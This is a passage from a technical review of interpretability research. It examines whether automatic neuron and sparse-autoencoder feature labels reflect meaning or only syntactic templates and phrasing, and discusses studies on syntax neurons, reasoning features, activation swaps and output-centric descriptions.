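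Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use this range. In each layer, they chose the 1% of feed-forward neurons whose totals over ordinary text were distributed least like a bell curve, without considering whether the neurons responded to grammar. Such neurons tend to give very different totals to similar inputs. The team then set these neurons' negative totals to zero and left the positive ones unchanged.

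They compared the result with two controls. One made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The other made it to neurons whose totals were close to a bell curve. This second group was much larger, between 20% and 50% of each layer, and was chosen to harm the model's general prediction of text by the same amount. The table shows how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in Targeted Syntactic Evaluation, a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs on which guessing would score 50%.

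| Model | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.6% | 54.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

In Llama and Mistral, the change reduced accuracy almost to chance. The effect was much smaller on BLiMP, where Llama fell from 81.2% to 77.5%. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions, Llama lost about 4 points from changing the selected neurons and 11 from changing the larger group, so the damage from changing the selected neurons was fairly specific to grammar. Qwen lost about 2 points on these tests in both cases.

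Individual neurons can distinguish between words even when their totals are negative. For neuron 5176 in an early layer of Pythia 1.4B, the team formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked for similar inputs with very different totals. Most of the top ten pairs contrasted grammatical words, such as the preposition "for" and the determiner "the". In eight of the ten, both totals were negative. Neuron 4457 separated prepositions from determiners more generally, and neuron 4093 separated past-tense verbs from other words. But neuron 1168 separated the word "and" from everything else. Prepositions and determiners are also short lists of common words, so a neuron could distinguish them by recognising the words themselves.

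The usual labelling method would miss these differences, because top-activating examples come from the other end of the range. A neuron could fire strongly on weekdays, be labelled accurately for them, and still distinguish grammatical contexts whenever its total is negative. Separate labels for negative activations, like those on the arithmetic neuron in Llama, only partly solve this, because in a gated neuron the sum that Kong and colleagues changed can be negative and still produce a positive activation if the other sum is negative too. Positive totals also matter, since removing them from the selected neurons harmed general prediction more than removing the negative ones did.

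The activation on "on Google" is above zero, so this range cannot explain it, but the range is another reason to record totals in the crossed test.

### The class of the next word

Some neurons may help predict grammar rather than recognise it. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B that help determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used unfinished sentences that GPT-4o-mini completed ten times, always starting with the same class of word as the original continuation. For each sentence, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the prediction, then kept neurons that were often among the top contributors for one class and significantly less often for others.

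This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total. The table shows how often disabling them changed the class of the predicted word, compared with disabling the same number of random neurons.

| Original prediction | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The random neurons are a weak baseline because the selected ones were already among the strongest contributors to the model's predictions. Disabling equally strong neurons with no link to a word class would show how much of the effect is specific to grammar. Saki Norouzi and colleagues also report that 97 neurons in the last layer are enough to identify the next word's class 91% of the time. But the classifier is given a list of the neurons that contributed most to the model's prediction, and calculating those contributions already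 requires the prediction.

A neuron of this kind could be active at "on" because a noun is likely to follow. The weekday neuron seems to respond one word later, at the name itself, but it could also be active because of what is likely to follow. A sentence often continues with a comma or a new clause after both "on Wednesday" and "on Google".

Estimates of how many neurons track grammar vary with the method and the model. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looks for feed-forward neurons whose activations rise and fall in time with the phrases or sentences in a text. In the layers where they were most common, such neurons made up 4.5% of the total in Llama 3.1 and 27% in the first Gemma model. These figures may include neurons that respond only to one class of word, because such neurons could show the same rhythm if that class appeared once in every phrase.

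### Structure and meaning in the same unit

A neuron can fire on a template without specialising in grammar. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that the same units in language models often carry both syntax and meaning, even though combining units in the right way can separate the two. For example, suppose one unit has the value g + m and another has g − m, where g is a grammatical signal and m is a signal about meaning. Both units respond to both signals, but adding their values gives 2g, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2m.

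Saha and colleagues learned such combinations from sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence with the same template but different words. They then checked whether each combination mainly retrieved sentences that matched in the intended way. The units they studied are numbers in a vector averaged over the whole sentence, so the result does not directly describe feed-forward neurons. But if neurons mix the two signals in the same way, a strong enough grammatical signal could make a neuron fire even when the meaning in its label is absent. This is a reason to expect template firing even from neurons that a search for grammar would not select.

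None of these studies measures how often this happens in neurons labelled with a meaning. Most selected units for their connection to grammar, without checking whether existing labels described those units correctly. The published percentages would be the same whether the 5,228 Llama neurons all had accurate grammatical labels or many had labels like "days of the week".

GPT-2 XL is the obvious model to study, since OpenAI labelled all its feed-forward neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues included this model, but they located residual-stream units, which have no OpenAI labels. Researchers could repeat the search on the feed-forward neurons and look up the label of each one selected. To estimate how common the problem is, they would also need to run the crossed test on a random sample of neurons labelled with a meaning.

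## Sparse autoencoder features that follow phrasing instead of the labelled concept

Saha and colleagues could separate grammar from meaning by combining units in the right way. Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find such combinations automatically, though several groups have since gone back to neurons. The hope rests on superposition, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes as a leading explanation of why neurons respond to unrelated things. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each neuron has to help represent several. An SAE has many more features than the model has neurons, so it could give each concept its own feature.

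In place of the "on" neuron, a sparse autoencoder would ideally learn one feature for the word "on", another for days of the week and a third for internet platforms. "On Google" would activate the first and third, and the label "days of the week" would fit the second exactly.

Training does not guarantee that an SAE learns separate features for "on" and for weekdays. Many SAEs minimise the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of their features' activations. Suppose that "on" and a weekday each add a step of length 1 to the vector, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features need activations of 1 each, a total of 2. One merged feature that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so the penalty favours the merged feature whenever the two occur together. An SAE feature's activation, much like a neuron's,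 depends on a weighted sum and a cut-off. At "Google" in "on Google", the merged feature's sum would be 0.71, half its value at "Wednesday", so the feature could fire there too. A real SAE may still learn separate features if "on" and weekdays often occur apart.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that standard SAEs mostly recover local patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. They plotted the SAE activations for the last 20 tokens of exam questions. With the Matryoshka SAE, a widely used design, the tokens clustered clearly by part of speech but hardly at all by exam subject.

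A feature can validly combine grammar with a word. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats such combinations as the correct answer and checks SAE features against pairs such as "actor" in the subject position. A feature like this becomes a problem when its label mentions only meaning.

### Why a penalty can favour a cue

Reasoning is a harder test for SAEs than days of the week, because it can take almost any form. Several studies have reported SAE features for reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask whether these features respond to reasoning itself or only to the phrases that usually come with it. They begin with a mathematical model of the activation vector h on reasoning text:

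h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's size. The random vector g represents everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to one another. Its average squared length is 1, and b scales it.

The SAE describes h with a list of numbers z, one for each of the k directions. It chooses the list that minimises

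‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector Wz, where W contains the k directions. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, multiplied by the penalty strength λ. Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution treats each one separately. It moves every number towards zero by λ/2, and sets numbers whose size is below λ/2 to zero. The cue's number becomes a − λ/2, so it stays above zero whenever the cue's size a exceeds λ/2.

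The variation has to divide its length among many directions. Its number in each direction has a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows, while the cut-off stays at λ/2. The ratio of the cut-off to this standard deviation is

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

According to Theorem 3.1, the share of the variation's squared length that survives is, on average, at most

√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

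The table works this out for λ/b = 0.4. The last column uses an exact formula from the proof.

| Directions (k − 1) | u | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 225 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

With the same penalty, the cue survives if a is more than 0.2b. If the cue is half as large as the variation (a = 0.5b), its length falls to 0.3b, which leaves 36% of its squared length, however many directions the variation has. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the K largest activations. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for these SAEs. With 10 active features and variation over 1,000 directions, at most about 17% of the variation's squared length survives.

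The theorem assumes that the SAE already has the right directions and that they are all perpendicular. A real SAE has to learn its features, and it usually has far more features than the vector has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. The variation between real pieces of reasoning is also unlikely to be spread evenly across directions. If much of it lay in a few directions, those could remain despite the penalty.

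The theorem also doesn't specify what the cue is. The mathematics would be the same if v₁ represented reasoning and the variation represented its wording. An SAE of this kind keeps whatever is stable and simple, and only experiments can show whether that is a phrase or a meaning. For a narrow category such as days of the week, the meaning could easily be the stable part.

### Inserting a few words

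For the experiments, the team chose features in the way earlier studies had. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the source of the reasoning or the ranking method. The six models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters. (One configuration had only 78 features that qualified.)

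The reasoning text came from AI-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems and from step-by-step answers to general questions. Features for reasoning in general should rank highly on both sources. But in the six comparisons Ma and colleagues report, all in Gemma 3 models, the two sources' lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32. The 64-token passage length may partly explain the small overlap, since passages that short can include the opening phrases of an argument but often not the argument itself.

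The team then looked for the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the reasoning passages. They inserted three of these tokens, or one or two short sequences of them, into general text, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by whichever had the largest effect. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond to these insertions, because a few extra words do not turn a passage into reasoning.

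A feature counted as responding if the insertion raised its activation by a d of at least 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded in the 14 main configurations, and between 43% and 96% in the other eight. The table gives five examples, as percentages of the features tested.

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Any response | Large response (d of at least 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | mathematics | 90 | 58 |
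| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | mathematics | 83 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | general questions | 59 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | mathematics | 45 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | general questions | 43 | 1 |

A d of 0.2 is a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, a random altered passage would have a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At a d of 0.8, it would be 71%. The large responses are therefore better evidence that a few words are enough to activate a feature strongly. Between 23% and 66% of features responded this strongly in the main configurations, but only 1% to 8% did in the two Gemma 2 models.

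Ma and colleagues also report activation values for Gemma 3 12B at layer 22. Inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate this average. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 measured on reasoning text.

The team does not describe a control with random tokens, so some of the response may come from disrupting the passage with any unexpected words. This control is more important in light of another measurement, the share of a feature's total activation on reasoning text that came from its 30 strongest tokens. In Gemma 3 4B at layer 17, these tokens supplied more than half of the activation for only 32 of the 100 mathematics features, yet 90 responded to insertion. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 27, with general questions, the figures were 78 and 64. If insertion simply revealed which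 features depend on a few tokens, fewer features should have responded in the first configuration than in the second. A feature can respond to a token without depending on it for most of its activation, which may explain part of the mismatch.

This test mainly detects lexical matches. In the one configuration where the team compared the methods, prepending three tokens to the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features. These isolated tokens do not reproduce the template they came from, so a feature that responds to them can activate without it.

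### Counterexamples that keep the frame

Features that did not clearly respond to inserted tokens might depend on something more abstract, so the team looked for counterexamples. They tested up to 20 of these features in each configuration, for a total of 248 across the main configurations. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the feature's strongest tokens and some passages that activated it, and the model proposed a pattern that the feature might follow. It then wrote five passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern.

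A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. These thresholds are stricter than those in the audit of neuron explanations, where any activation above zero counted. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini 3 Pro then judged from all the results whether the feature represented reasoning.

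None of the 248 features met the criteria, nor did any feature in 126 further tests in the other configurations. Many features responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out". Others responded to the formal language of explanations, such as "We are given" and "The problem asks".

The team published the full results for 20 features of Gemma 3 4B. Four of them show how the two kinds of counterexample work:

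| Feature | What it follows, according to Gemini | Fires without reasoning | Silent on a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | the phrase "First, I need to" | "First, I need to wipe the table." | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." |
| 163 | "To [verb]", then words such as "first" and "need" | "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path" | "Humor relies on complex human traits missing in current software." |
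| 3810 | "First, I need to [verb]" or "To tackle this... effectively" | "To tackle this awkward dinner effectively, I need to identify a safe topic" | "First, we have to retrieve the main formula for a rectangle's area." |
| 13118 | words such as "separately" and "individually" | "I need to wrap the plates separately." | "This strategy gives us the total duration by combining the two parts." |

Of the 20 descriptions, 13 mention syntax, six are about vocabulary and one is about a fixed phrase. But "syntactic template" has a looser meaning in Gemini's descriptions than in this report. "First, I need to wipe the table" shares both a template and the words "First, I need to" with the opening of a solution about marbles. Feature 3810 did not activate on "First, we have to retrieve", which has nearly the same sequence of parts of speech but different wording. This is only one sentence, but it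 suggests that the feature depends on particular words as well as their arrangement. The same may be true of the "on" neuron.

Token insertion used sequences of at most three tokens, so it would have missed some fixed phrases. "First, I need to" has at least five tokens, counting the comma, so a feature for this exact phrase could seem to depend on the wider context. Passing the first test and failing the second therefore does not prove that a feature responds to grammatical structure. This could be tested by keeping the template and replacing the small words, as in "Later, they hope to wipe the table". A feature that followed the template alone would still fire.

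### How to read zero out of 248

Under Ma and colleagues' strict criteria, a genuine reasoning feature must fire on reasoning in many subject areas, stay inactive on text that contains the usual phrases but no reasoning, and keep firing when a paraphrase changes the style but not the logic. Repeating the search makes the test harder to pass, because ten rounds allow 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If a feature gave the right result on 90% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would fail at least three of the 50 about 89% of the time. At 95%, the probability would be 46%.

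Most features failed much sooner than that. The team reports the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of them needed no more than two. Those 115 must have failed at least three of the first ten attempts of each kind, so the length of the search does not explain most of the result.

Some of the published counterexamples are doubtful, however. The team's definition of reasoning includes planning, yet one of the passages "without reasoning" begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". The narrator then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre looks low. Directions for reaching a ruined temple or assembling a bookshelf are also plans of a kind. Conversely, one paraphrase meant to preserve reasoning begins with a plain statement, "Surrounding information allows AI systems to interpret user intent correctly".

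Other examples are convincing. A passage about being late for work that begins "First, I need to catch my breath" strongly activated feature 13167. Feature 4010 did not activate on a paraphrased calculation of how many stamps a girl had left after losing one. But the same model wrote the counterexamples and judged the features, and the team reports no independent human check.

A positive control would help more than a longer search. The team could have run the same procedure on a feature already known to follow a meaning across different wordings, to check that such a feature can pass, but they do not describe doing so. If the test is sound and the 248 features are a fair sample, probably less than about 1.2% of such candidates are genuine reasoning features. Without the control, the result might instead mean that hardly any feature could pass, whatever it represents.

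The team limits its conclusion to single features chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text. A feature could respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, and information about reasoning could be spread over many features. These results are strong evidence that a difference in average activation is not enough to justify the label "reasoning". They are weaker evidence about features with narrower labels. People usually write those labels from top-activating examples, and scoring them has its own problems.

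Some researchers defend reasoning features by pointing to their effects. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, amplified features linked to reasoning vocabulary, which raised scores on difficult benchmarks by 2.2% and made the models' written reasoning 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make keywords for a strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model. Using them to redirect the model from wrong approaches to correct ones raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

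When Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. But they tried only one strength, twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and an intervention that large could harm a model whatever the feature represents.

Even if amplifying a feature made a model more accurate, that would not show that the feature represents reasoning. Amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and writing the word could lead it to check its work. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking improved its math results. So a feature can follow phrasing and still be useful for controlling a model.

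### Sorting 1,000 features at a time

The reasoning features were a selected group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, instead drew 1,000 features at random from each of several SAEs, all trained on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each SAE had 65,536 features. A language model judged every sampled feature from ten passages that activated it strongly, each from a different document, and chose one of three classes:

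- **Surface rule:** one rule about form explains at least eight passages. The rule can be a word, a fixed phrase, punctuation or local syntax.
- **Concept:** a shared meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six passages, and no surface rule is sufficient.
- **No reusable rule:** nothing explains at least six passages.

In a standard SAE, which processes each token separately, 17.2% of features needed a concept. The team compared this with SAEs that process chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The figure was 34.8% for the Mean-Chunk SAE, which learns to rebuild the average of a chunk's token vectors. Another design, Joint-Chunk, also learns to predict the neighbouring chunk, and three versions of it reached between 29.5% and 34.4%. With samples of 1,000, chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

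The remaining 82.8% of the standard SAE's features include both those that follow surface rules and those with no reusable rule, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many fall into each class. The surface-rule class also combines local syntax with single words and punctuation, so the census gives no rate for structural matches. The judge saw only strong activations, so a feature that fired strongly on weekdays and more weakly on "on Google" could count as a concept.

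The same census included the temporal SAE, which Bhalla and colleagues designed to separate meaning from syntax. A fifth of its features are trained to stay similar from one token to the next, on the theory that a passage's topic changes slowly while its grammar changes with every word. In the original experiments, this made topics much easier to identify from the features, with little or no loss of information about parts of speech. But in the census, only 16.8% of its features needed a concept, no more than in the standard SAE. About 200 of the 1,000 sampled features would have come from the specially trained fifth, so an improvement there could be hard to see in the overall rate.

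Averaging over a chunk reduces the influence of single words. In a chunk of 64 tokens, "Google" contributes one sixty-fourth of the average, so a feature for the two words "on Google" would help little in reconstructing that average. This may explain why more chunk-level features follow a concept. But averaging also leaves each feature with one activation for the whole chunk, which doesn't show which word caused it, so chunk-level features cannot replace a label for the "on" neuron.

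Wang and colleagues also tested whether features detect backtracking, in which someone abandons one approach and tries another. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue word "wait", which also appears in sentences with no backtracking, such as "Please wait by the entrance". For each SAE, the team chose the feature that best distinguished backtracking from other text, then tested it on new passages that contained backtracking but no cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the standard and temporal SAEs each detected under 5%.

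The comparison gives the chunk-level SAE an advantage, because the team removed the words that had activated the two token-level SAEs but did not remove words based on their effect on the chunk-level feature. They argue that this is the case that matters in practice, when someone is searching for reasoning that lacks the familiar words. Even so, the usual cue words alone can't easily explain why the chunk-level feature detected 66% of the passages. This result suggests that a single feature can follow some of the meaning of backtracking across different wordings, though the team did not look for counterexamples designed for that feature.

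## What a neuron adds to the output, and whether the firing is an error

Most tests so far compare a label with the inputs that make a neuron or feature fire. They can show that "on Google" falls outside the label "days of the week", but not whether the model does anything wrong when the neuron fires there. That depends on what the neuron contributes to the next-word prediction.

The firing on "on Google" can be explained in three ways. The label may be too narrow, and "names after 'on'" might describe the neuron correctly. A single neuron may be the wrong unit to label, because the model represents weekdays only in the combined activity of many neurons. Or the neuron may have a single function that shows in its effect on the output but not in the inputs that activate it, such as making a comma more likely after phrases like "on Wednesday" and "on Google". The first and third explanations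 can both be true, but if a single neuron is the wrong unit, rewriting its label will not help much.

### Swapping activations between prompts

The main evidence that neurons are the wrong unit comes from the interchange interventions, the other half of the audit by Huang and colleagues. To test whether the model uses the concepts in its neurons' labels, the team chose six concepts that together cover 27% of OpenAI's labels. For each concept, they wrote two tasks in which the right answer depends on that concept.

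| Concept | Share of labels | One of the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | convert "2 miles" to kilometres |
| Verbs | 9% | change "play" to "played" after "last night" |
| Locations | 4% | complete "The capital of Canada is" |
| Names of people | 1% | continue with "she" after "Alice" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | name today's weekday, given yesterday's |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | continue with "were" after "the trees, which" |

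For each task, the team chose at least 30 words or phrases for which GPT-2 XL gave the right answer, and randomly paired their prompts to make 256 pairs. They copied activations from one prompt in each pair into the other and counted how often the answer changed to the first prompt's answer. They copied activations at the word that expresses the concept in the lower half of the network, and at the last token of the prompt in the upper half.

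The team swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They ranked the neurons using the explanations and their scores, at random, or by favouring those that were highly active on words for the concept and less active on the other words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons picked by explanation did about as well as the random ones, while those picked by correlation did far better. The only exception was numbers, where the neurons picked by explanation beat the random ones but still did far worse than those picked by correlation. Huang and colleagues point out that someone using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would therefore do about as well by choosing at random.

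Even the correlation ranking did not narrow the effect down to a few neurons. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causal effects, because a concept may be spread over many neurons and a neuron may help represent several concepts.

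### What a failed swap can mean

A neuron can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone. Suppose that GPT-2 XL scores "Thursday" 2 points higher than "Saturday" as the next word, and that ten neurons share the information about which day yesterday was. If swapping each neuron shifts the balance by 0.3 points, the answer stays the same after six swaps and changes with the seventh. Every neuron contributes equally, but if each were tested alone by whether the answer changes, it would score zero. The indirect effect from the agreement studies, which compares probabilities instead of final answers, would be 0.35 for each neuron.

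Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each understandable, which weakens the argument that neurons are the wrong unit because no single neuron changes the answer.

Another problem with the audit's swaps is that both prompts in each pair contained an example of the same concept. A neuron that fired equally on every weekday would have the same activation in both, so the swap would change nothing even if the neuron's label was accurate. The swap tests whether a neuron distinguishes between weekdays, which the label "days of the week" does not imply. This objection applies mainly to single neurons. It cannot explain why the correlation ranking did so much better, since that ranking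 also selected neurons by their response to the concept as a whole.

A separate disadvantage for the explanations is that some concepts are rare. If labels about time expressions were spread evenly over the network, each layer would have about 19. The smallest group the team swapped was 1% of a layer, or 64 neurons, so most of its labels would have been about something else. Labels about numbers, the one concept on which explanations beat chance, would fill a group of more than 800 neurons. Rarity doesn't fully explain the poor results, though, because labels about verbs are also common, and neurons with those labels did no better than random ones.

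The task closest to the "on" neuron is the one about the next day, but its example prompt begins "Yesterday was Wednesday", where the weekday follows "was" rather than "on". If the neuron behaves as described, it would not fire on such prompts, so swapping its activation from one into another would have almost no effect. Huang and colleagues report when this neuron fires, but not how changing its activation affects the output.

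In at least one clear case, changing a single neuron's activation changes a model's answers. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. In most of the examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas").

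This neuron was atypical because the team picked it for having the highest estimated contribution in a group of neurons whose labels all mention capitals. They also rescaled its activation instead of copying one from another prompt, and the model is larger and newer than GPT-2 XL. The result shows that a single neuron can have a large effect, but not how many neurons do. The neuron's automatic label is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", which includes a word, a context and, indirectly, what should come next. A label that mentioned only the word "is" would have described many of the same firings but not the neuron's effect.

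### Describing the output as well as the input

Most labels describe only inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, add two ways to describe what a neuron or SAE feature does to the output. The method they call VocabProj starts from the fixed vector v that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and computes

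w = W · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and W is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest and lowest entries of w show which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses most directly. An explainer model then writes a description from the 50 tokens at each end. The other method, TokenChange, sets the activation to a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most.

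The team tested each description twice. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one that the model had written with the neuron amplified and two that it had written with other neurons amplified. The judge had to pick the set that fit the description, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

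For 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from top-activating examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 74% for TokenChange and 71.2% for VocabProj, which both describe a neuron by its effect on the output. The order was reversed on the output test. Descriptions that combined all three methods generally did best on both tests.

The input test would not catch the problem with the weekday label. Suppose two of the five weekday sentences contained "on Wednesday" and one of the five others contained "on Google". The second invented neuron's activations would then average 0.28 on the weekday sentences and 0.06 on the others, so "days of the week" would pass easily.

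The two kinds of description often differed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The team saw no clear relation for the remaining 13%.

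One feature in the group that made sense together is nearly the reverse of the "on" neuron. Its input description is about political events and milestones, and its output description is about days, weeks and months. Someone who checked only its inputs would not have connected it with time. Another feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the word "war", as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

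Output descriptions can also be incomplete or misleading. VocabProj did worse in early layers, where later layers can still transform a neuron's contribution before it reaches the output. Both methods describe effects through tokens in the vocabulary, so they may work poorly for functions that are hard to express as a list of words. For example, a neuron that made any noun more likely could produce a list of nouns with no common topic, and an explainer might wrongly report one.

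### One contribution from unrelated inputs

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used this view of neurons to challenge the standard argument from polysemanticity. They looked at what neurons contribute each time they fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It is active when a prompt calls for the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when a prompt calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Its automatic description, which someone would normally use to judge whether a firing was spurious, does not mention John. (The neuron's activation is negative in these cases and its fixed vector points away from "John", so the product of the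 two points towards it.)

At least one of these firings would probably count as spurious under the old label, but both are correct when judged by their effect on the output. The prompts need not contain the word "John", so looking for a word they share wouldn't reveal the connection.

The 1% figure covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, not the range of inputs that make it fire. Because a neuron's vector is fixed, two firings with activations of the same sign push the output in the same direction. For "John", this shared contribution is useful in both prompts. But a neuron's contribution could also be useful in one context and unhelpful in another, even if the neuron never contributes two concepts at once.

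*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, describes a similar mistake. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" would come next. The analysis tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

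Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The estimate depends on how far down the range of activations one looks. The Titanic neuron fires more weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines, and its firing on "on Google" could also be one of these weaker activations.

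### Firings grouped by what causes and uses them

Tigges and colleagues give a more systematic account in the essay's companion paper. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output, and sorted its firings into groups called modes. Two passages can belong to the same mode despite having little obvious in common, if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

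This method could help interpret the "on" neuron. If the same earlier neurons made it fire at both "Wednesday" and "Google", and the same later neurons used its output, the two phrases would belong to one mode, and the label "days of the week" would misdescribe the neuron's role. Two separate modes would suggest that the neuron serves two purposes after the same preposition.

Neurons had most of their influence on later processing when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each token, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So if "on Google" activates a neuron only weakly, the firing may make little difference, although an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare phrase.

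The weekday mistake could more easily go unnoticed in the paper's test of labels, which found 95% accuracy at distinguishing passages where a neuron fires from random text. Suppose a judge with the label "days of the week" sees 100 passages on which the "on" neuron fires, 90 with weekdays and 10 with platforms, and 100 random passages with neither. The judge will be wrong only about the 10 platform passages and will score 95%. If the random passages were replaced by 100 with a weekday but no "on", the same judge would score 45%.

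Random text rarely contains a phrase that shares the grammar of a neuron's top examples, so a high score against it is little evidence about templates. The paper's abstract gives no accuracy for harder negatives, such as passages with the same preposition and a different kind of name, and its other results don't fill this gap. Using a description, the team could simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. But this result doesn't cover weaker activations, where a template without the labelled meaning is most likely to appear.

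Two replies on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, question how far the Goodfire results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the value of an explanation lies in predicting what happens in new situations, and that everything depends on which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters asks for tests on inputs including nonsense text, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Nonsense text that kept the templates intact might separate grammar from meaning, but the post does not propose sentences matched for grammar.

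inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model needs at each token to keep its prediction error within the same 2.9% limit. Across 23 open models, larger models in a family generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

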